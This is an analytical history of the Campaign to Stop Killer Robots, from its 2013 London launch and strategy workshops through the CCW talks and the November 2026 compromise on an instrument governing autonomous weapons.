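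The committee was less successful at drawing its leadership from around the world. Its four national members in 2013 were British, Canadian, Dutch and Japanese. By 2018 it had added Amnesty International and a Latin American network, SEHLAC, but its rules still listed more participation from the Global South, "particularly Africa and the Middle East", as a goal.

### London, 22 and 23 April 2013

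The day before the launch, campaigners met at the Human Rights Action Centre, in Amnesty International's British offices. Williams pointed out that the landmine campaign had held its first NGO conference in London twenty years earlier. The participants spent the morning in small workshops on the case for a ban and the afternoon discussing how to get one. Many had come to find out more before committing. Brian Wood of Amnesty, which had just joined the campaign, thanked everyone who had "pursued" Amnesty and said it still needed to explain to its own members what these weapons were.

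The campaign published two sets of attendance figures for the conference. In the launch statement, it counted 60 people from 33 NGOs. In the conference report she finished four months later, Wareham counted 65 people from 30 groups, 13 of which had joined the campaign. The later figures are preferable because she had time to check them and attached a list of participants. However, the list has fewer than 60 names and omits the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, although WILPF US's *The Campaign to Fight Killer Robots* includes a photograph of the League's Beatrice Fihn at the conference.

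The campaign had more members than the 13 that attended. At the end of 2013 it reported that its membership had doubled since the launch to 48 NGOs, so it must have had about two dozen in April. Most attendees were British, and Drone Wars UK, the Quakers, Oxfam and Save the Children all sent someone.

Article 36 organised the next day's events, which began with a press briefing by the campaign's main speakers at the Frontline Club. At lunchtime a talking robot called David Wreckham handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square. British NGOs then delivered a letter asking Prime Minister David Cameron to clarify the government's policy on autonomous weapons and support a treaty banning them.

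In the afternoon campaigners briefed members of both houses of Parliament. Lord West, a retired admiral, called the idea of artificial intelligence choosing targets and delivering weapons "quite abhorrent" and wanted to make it illegal worldwide (Article 36, *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London*, 2013). His support was useful because people could not easily dismiss a former admiral as hostile to the armed forces. The Ministry of Defence told journalists that it had "no plans to replace skilled military personnel with fully autonomous systems". It added that the navy could use its Phalanx guns in an automatic mode but that a human operator oversaw the whole engagement (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Campaign launch in London*).

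In its launch statement, the campaign called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban". It wanted an international treaty, national laws and other measures to stop anyone from developing, making or using fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch had demanded the same in *Losing Humanity*, but the campaign dropped the report's requests for early weapon reviews and a code of conduct for roboticists, leaving a simpler demand that dozens of organisations could repeat.

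The statement was less precise than the report about which weapons the ban would cover. Docherty had included weapons with a human on the loop whose supervision was too limited to be effective. The campaign said it was concerned about weapons operating "without human supervision" and wanted to prohibit taking a human out of the loop. Read literally, this would leave out a weapon whose operator has only half a second to intervene. The campaigners had not intended this loophole, since they had discussed the problem the day before, but they had not yet agreed exactly which weapons the ban should cover.

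They also had to decide how seriously to take the name. Most participants in the conference's communications session liked it because they found it confrontational and easy to notice. Some thought the logo was boring. Sharkey assured the press that killer robots were weapons directed by computers, not "self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots." Williams, however, had opened her 2011 article with *The Terminator*, and the campaign had put a talking robot outside Parliament. Fortune (2013) wrote in *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* that the scene had "all the trappings of a sci-fi film" but a serious message. Robohub, a robotics website, explained that the campaign was preemptive because such weapons were not yet roaming war zones.

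Wareham remembered a harsher reception, writing in 2021 that media pundits "instantly derided" the name and called the goal futile and unrealistic. Fortune was a human rights activist, so his sympathy is poor evidence of what most journalists thought. By Wareham's account, officials were more welcoming, and some, including serving military officers, asked the campaigners why they had not come sooner.

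## The campaign's early strategy and its results

In August 2013 Wareham published the conclusions of the London workshops as the basis for the campaign's first work plan.

### Choices and postponements

The campaign's main choice was to demand a ban before any army had the weapons. Goose argued that once governments had put money into autonomous weapons and written them into their war plans, stopping them would be almost impossible. He thought that point might be five years away or thirty. Because the weapons did not yet exist, the danger was harder to demonstrate, but no government had an explicit policy of acquiring them either.

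Goose's model was the protocol on blinding lasers, which CCW states adopted in 1995, before armies regularly used such weapons. He thought it proved that campaigners did not have to wait for victims. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) gives a history that makes the precedent look less encouraging. When governments first discussed blinding lasers in the 1970s, they grouped them with other "future weapons", which seemed less urgent than napalm. The ban succeeded after Sweden and Switzerland raised lasers as a separate issue in 1986. By then the technology had advanced, and everyone could imagine being blinded. The ICRC relied more on expert advice than on public pressure.

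Blinding lasers were also a narrow category of weapon. The protocol covers lasers designed to blind people permanently and still allows armies to use others to measure distance or guide bombs. Autonomy can be added to almost any weapon, and Goose acknowledged that the campaign was trying to stop "a new method of warfare". The US military had little to lose by giving up blinding lasers, but it saw greater autonomy as its future.

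Goose expected moral revulsion, which he called the "ugh" factor, to win the argument. People reacted with disbelief when they learned that no human would be involved in a decision to kill. Participants in Asaro's workshop on ethics also preferred a moral argument, based on rights, because it would not depend on how well the robots performed. Asaro suggested appealing to professional pride with military audiences, since officers regard their work as honourable and would dislike being replaced by a computer. Participants in Nash's workshop on opponents were somewhat surprised that the weapons' supporters inside the armed forces seemed to be researchers and military lawyers, while the people who did the fighting resisted.

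The campaigners put off defining the weapons and choosing a negotiating forum. Participants in Docherty's legal workshop thought the campaign had to be able to say what it wanted to ban, but considered a definition premature because negotiators usually settle definitions last. Participants in Nash's workshop on international outreach advised against choosing a forum until the campaign had studied what positions governments were likely to take.

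Wareham said that the campaign would not seek a ban on armed drones, which a person still controls. Some participants worried that this would make drones look like the "good" weapons. Asaro replied that members could oppose drones on other grounds. The campaign kept its provocative name. Wareham thought science fiction had made it easier to picture a weapon nobody had built, because everyone already had an idea of a killer robot.

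Hannon reported that a treaty would require strong campaigns in individual countries, and several groups planned to press their governments through parliament. Participants thought Belgium might pass a national ban. Goose wanted a core group of friendly governments to lead the diplomacy, as in the landmine and cluster munition campaigns. Moyes asked for a lot of research, partly so that campaigners could cite more of it than their opponents could.

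### Doubts inside the coalition

Moyes reported that his technical workshop broadly agreed on human control over attacks, but found it hard to say what that required. A person who presses a button whenever a red light comes on, for example, is involved in the attack but contributes little to it. Guns that shoot down missiles heading for a ship leave people even less to do, yet the participants saw them as useful and acceptable. They also worried that any line they drew would legitimise the weapons on the permitted side.

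Nash's workshop suggested insisting on meaningful, accountable human control over every individual attack and making governments show that they had it. Taken literally, this requirement could rule out the ship's gun. The campaign needed either an exception for such guns or a separate rule for weapons aimed at people, but it had neither in April 2013.

Opponents could also argue that a ban would be impossible to verify, because an army could install the decisive software at the last minute. The workshop replied that other treaties offered many models for checking compliance. That answer is weak because a remotely piloted aircraft and an autonomous one may look identical to an inspector. A better answer came from Docherty's workshop, which expected a treaty to strengthen the stigma against the weapons. The protocol on blinding lasers also has no inspections.

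Several workshops discussed what to say if robots turned out to protect civilians better than soldiers do. Nash admitted that his group did not always have a "slam-dunk" reply to its opponents. Docherty's group recommended the precautionary principle, under which governments would ban the weapons without waiting to see how well they protected civilians. Asaro suggested that such robots were improbable and that dangerous ones were likely to spread. Both replies depend on the lack of evidence and would weaken if an army tested such a robot and published convincing results.

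### First results, 2012 to 2014

On 21 November 2012, before the campaign's launch and two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That was too soon for the report to have prompted it. Goose told the London conference that the directive was the first explicit written policy from any government. As he read it, the United States would not acquire fully autonomous weapons for up to ten years, although senior officials could override the policy. He took this as a sign of hesitation in the country that worried campaigners most.

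Goose was too hopeful, because the directive did not prohibit autonomous weapons. It allowed some kinds, including supervised guns that defend ships and bases, and required senior officials to approve others before development and again before use. When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, it kept the approval process and did not add a ban. In October 2026, the Pentagon began setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

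Nash's workshop argued that if Britain really had no plans for weapons without human control, it would benefit from a rule binding every other country as soon as possible. But in June 2013 Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that British weapons would always be under human control, that existing law was sufficient, and that the government would not support an international ban.

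Christof Heyns, Alston's successor as UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, helped the campaign. On 30 May 2013 he asked the Human Rights Council to call on all states to declare national moratoria on testing, producing, acquiring and using lethal autonomous robots until governments had agreed on an international framework. The campaigners had discussed moratoria in April as a step towards a ban. Heyns's support was valuable because he was a UN expert outside the coalition.

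In October ICRAC released a statement signed by 272 experts in computing, engineering, robotics and related fields. Sharkey had been coordinating it since before the London conference. The signatories said that machines should not decide whether to use violent force, and pointed to the lack of clear scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately or judge proportionality. The statement showed that concern extended well beyond ICRAC's founders, but its argument, like Docherty's, relied partly on the limits of current technology.

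On 15 November 2013, less than seven months after the launch, CCW states agreed to hold their first talks on autonomous weapons. France chaired the meeting, which took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Arkin and Sharkey both spoke, and delegates discussed the law, the ethics and the military uses of the weapons. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See favoured a ban. Few of them were likely to lead the kind of core group that Goose had in mind, and none was a leading developer of the technology.

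This was still fast for a campaign against weapons that had no victims. Rosert and Sauer report that governments almost unanimously credit civil society with bringing the subject into UN arms control. But the agreement also placed the talks, for the time being, in the CCW, where the need for consensus had already frustrated supporters of a landmine ban. The campaigners had left the choice of forum open.

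### Was the strategy at fault?

Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers and landmines, looking at how campaigners framed the issue, whom they tried to win over and where they sought a treaty. They concluded that the campaign had copied earlier successes too closely. Autonomy is more abstract and complex than a landmine, and it is less clear that autonomous weapons would break the basic rules of war. They recommended that campaigners emphasise human dignity over the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, ask for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban, and press for majority voting inside the CCW instead of taking the talks elsewhere.

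Campaigners had already raised the first two ideas in April 2013. Goose and Asaro wanted to lead with morality and rights, and Goose and Nash talked about meaningful human control. The criticism is therefore mainly about emphasis, and it is fair because the campaign's lawyers kept predicting what machines would be unable to do. Russia's conduct in November 2026 makes the third recommendation look less practical. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Inter Press Service that the CCW conference ended without formally adopting its agenda or rules of procedure. If states cannot agree even on the existing rules, they are unlikely to agree on a rule that removes their veto.

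Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek put more of the blame on the campaign's language. In *When stigmatization does not work* (2023), they argue that the campaign made autonomous weapons seem so extreme a threat that its warnings became counterproductive. Stigma worked against landmines, which were simple and had visible victims, but was less suited to a complex technology without victims. This explanation is plausible for some audiences, such as engineers and officers who knew how far existing machines were from the image in the campaign's name. It is less convincing as the main reason for the lack of a treaty. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), Løvold treats the vote as evidence of broad political support for controls. The strongest opponents of binding rules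 were countries with large arms industries, which had reasons to object whatever the campaign called the weapons.

Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political/-Science-/Fiction Nexus* (2016) examines the role of science fiction in the campaign, drawing on interviews with its leaders and observation of its events. Films made the danger easy to imagine, but a comparison with the Terminator could also make campaigners look foolish, so they had reason both to use such comparisons and to be careful with them. Wareham and Sharkey had shown both attitudes in 2013. The early results suggest that the campaign's name did not prevent governments from taking the issue seriously, though nobody has shown whether a less dramatic name would have persuaded more of them.

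When the CCW's Sixth Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations in December 2021, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots blamed the consensus rule. It accused a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, of using the rule to hold the majority "hostage", and said those states were already investing heavily in the weapons. It hoped that other states would start treaty negotiations in 2022, but they did not. The rule allowed a few governments to stop the talks, but the majority could still have left the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban had done when they wrote their own treaty within two years. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons may have stayed because they were less willing to accept a treaty that the main developers would not sign.

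Studying states that changed their minds could show which explanation is better. If diplomats' records showed governments moving towards a treaty when campaigners talked about dignity and away from it when they talked about killer robots, the critics of the strategy would be right. If governments' positions followed their arms programmes whatever campaigners argued, the campaign's explanation would be better.

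### From a total ban to two tiers

The campaign later dropped its demand for a comprehensive ban. In November 2019, half a year before Rosert and Sauer's article appeared, it proposed a treaty that would establish a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, prohibit some weapons, and set requirements for others. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, supports this "two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations" as a basis for negotiations.

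The first tier of its proposal would prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and autonomous weapons that target people. The second would regulate other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where and for how long they may operate and what they may attack. The ICRC recommended a similar division in 2021. Having two tiers addresses the problem that had troubled participants in Moyes's workshop, because a ship's gun that fires only at missiles can fall into the second tier. But governments can accept this structure and then argue for years about which weapons belong in each tier.

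The campaign has also widened its mandate to cover AI targeting tools, which suggest targets for people to approve. At an international summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) called for laws instead of guidelines and pointed to harm already done in Gaza and Ukraine. The original ban would not have covered these tools, because a person formally approves each target. But when an analyst approves each suggestion in a few seconds, the process is close to the red light and the button that Moyes described in 2013. The wider mandate therefore follows from the demand for meaningful control. It also brings the campaign into conflict with armies over tools they already use, a conflict the founders had hoped to avoid by acting early and leaving drones out.

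That early opportunity has largely gone. The ICRC wrote before the November 2026 conference that autonomous weapons were spreading fast. NPR (2026) reported more cautiously in *Killer robots* that people remained in control "for now", though very remotely, of the semi-autonomous drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. The two accounts differ partly over how little human involvement makes a weapon autonomous. On either account, a treaty would now have to restrain existing weapons programmes, which Goose had warned would be far harder.

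### The CCW decision of November 2026

In 2023 CCW states told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft, the "rolling text", from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

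The argument over what these weapons are continued after the report. In October 2026, EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, published *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, with the phrase "consensus without agreement" posed as a question in its subtitle. Docherty's workshop was right that negotiators could start without a definition, but thirteen years later the lack of an agreed one still let governments support rules in general while disagreeing about what the rules would cover.

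On 23 October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries from different regions had asked for a faster schedule, with 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027. They were the sort of core group Goose had called for. Stop Killer Robots' *Advocacy briefing* (2026) urged states to mandate negotiations on a legal instrument. A week before the conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to take decisive action would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Midway through the conference, the campaign published its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

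Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates met informally. The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc relates that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts. In the last hours, Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing, according to a Brazilian diplomat.

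At 4:30 on the morning of 21 November, the negotiators announced a compromise. Its central instruction, which Rauf quotes, is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The instruction does not use the word "negotiate", and Rauf says that "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed at Russia's insistence. The decision also leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. The compromise is weaker than Schialer's proposal but goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which asked experts only for elements of an instrument. According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), the conference chair, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said that states would now have to work out which weapons to ban and which to regulate. If he is right, the two-tier structure has survived the removal of "prohibitions and restrictions".

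Stop Killer Robots said the mandate was watered-down and did not genuinely open the way to a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch called the result disappointing. The ICRC, which had wanted binding rules within a year, said it regretted the decision. In 2023 its president and the UN secretary-general had jointly asked states to finish negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026. Delegates were still repeating that call two years later, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. States will miss that deadline. A diplomat from a country that favours new laws told Reuters (2026) that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

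Some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare for talks outside the CCW. Rauf thinks this depends on whether the next two years produce anything meaningful and, if they do not, whether the majority is willing to move. The choice of forum that the campaigners postponed in 2013 is therefore open again. Outside the CCW, supporters of a treaty could adopt one by majority vote, but they could not make Russia, the United States or Israel join.
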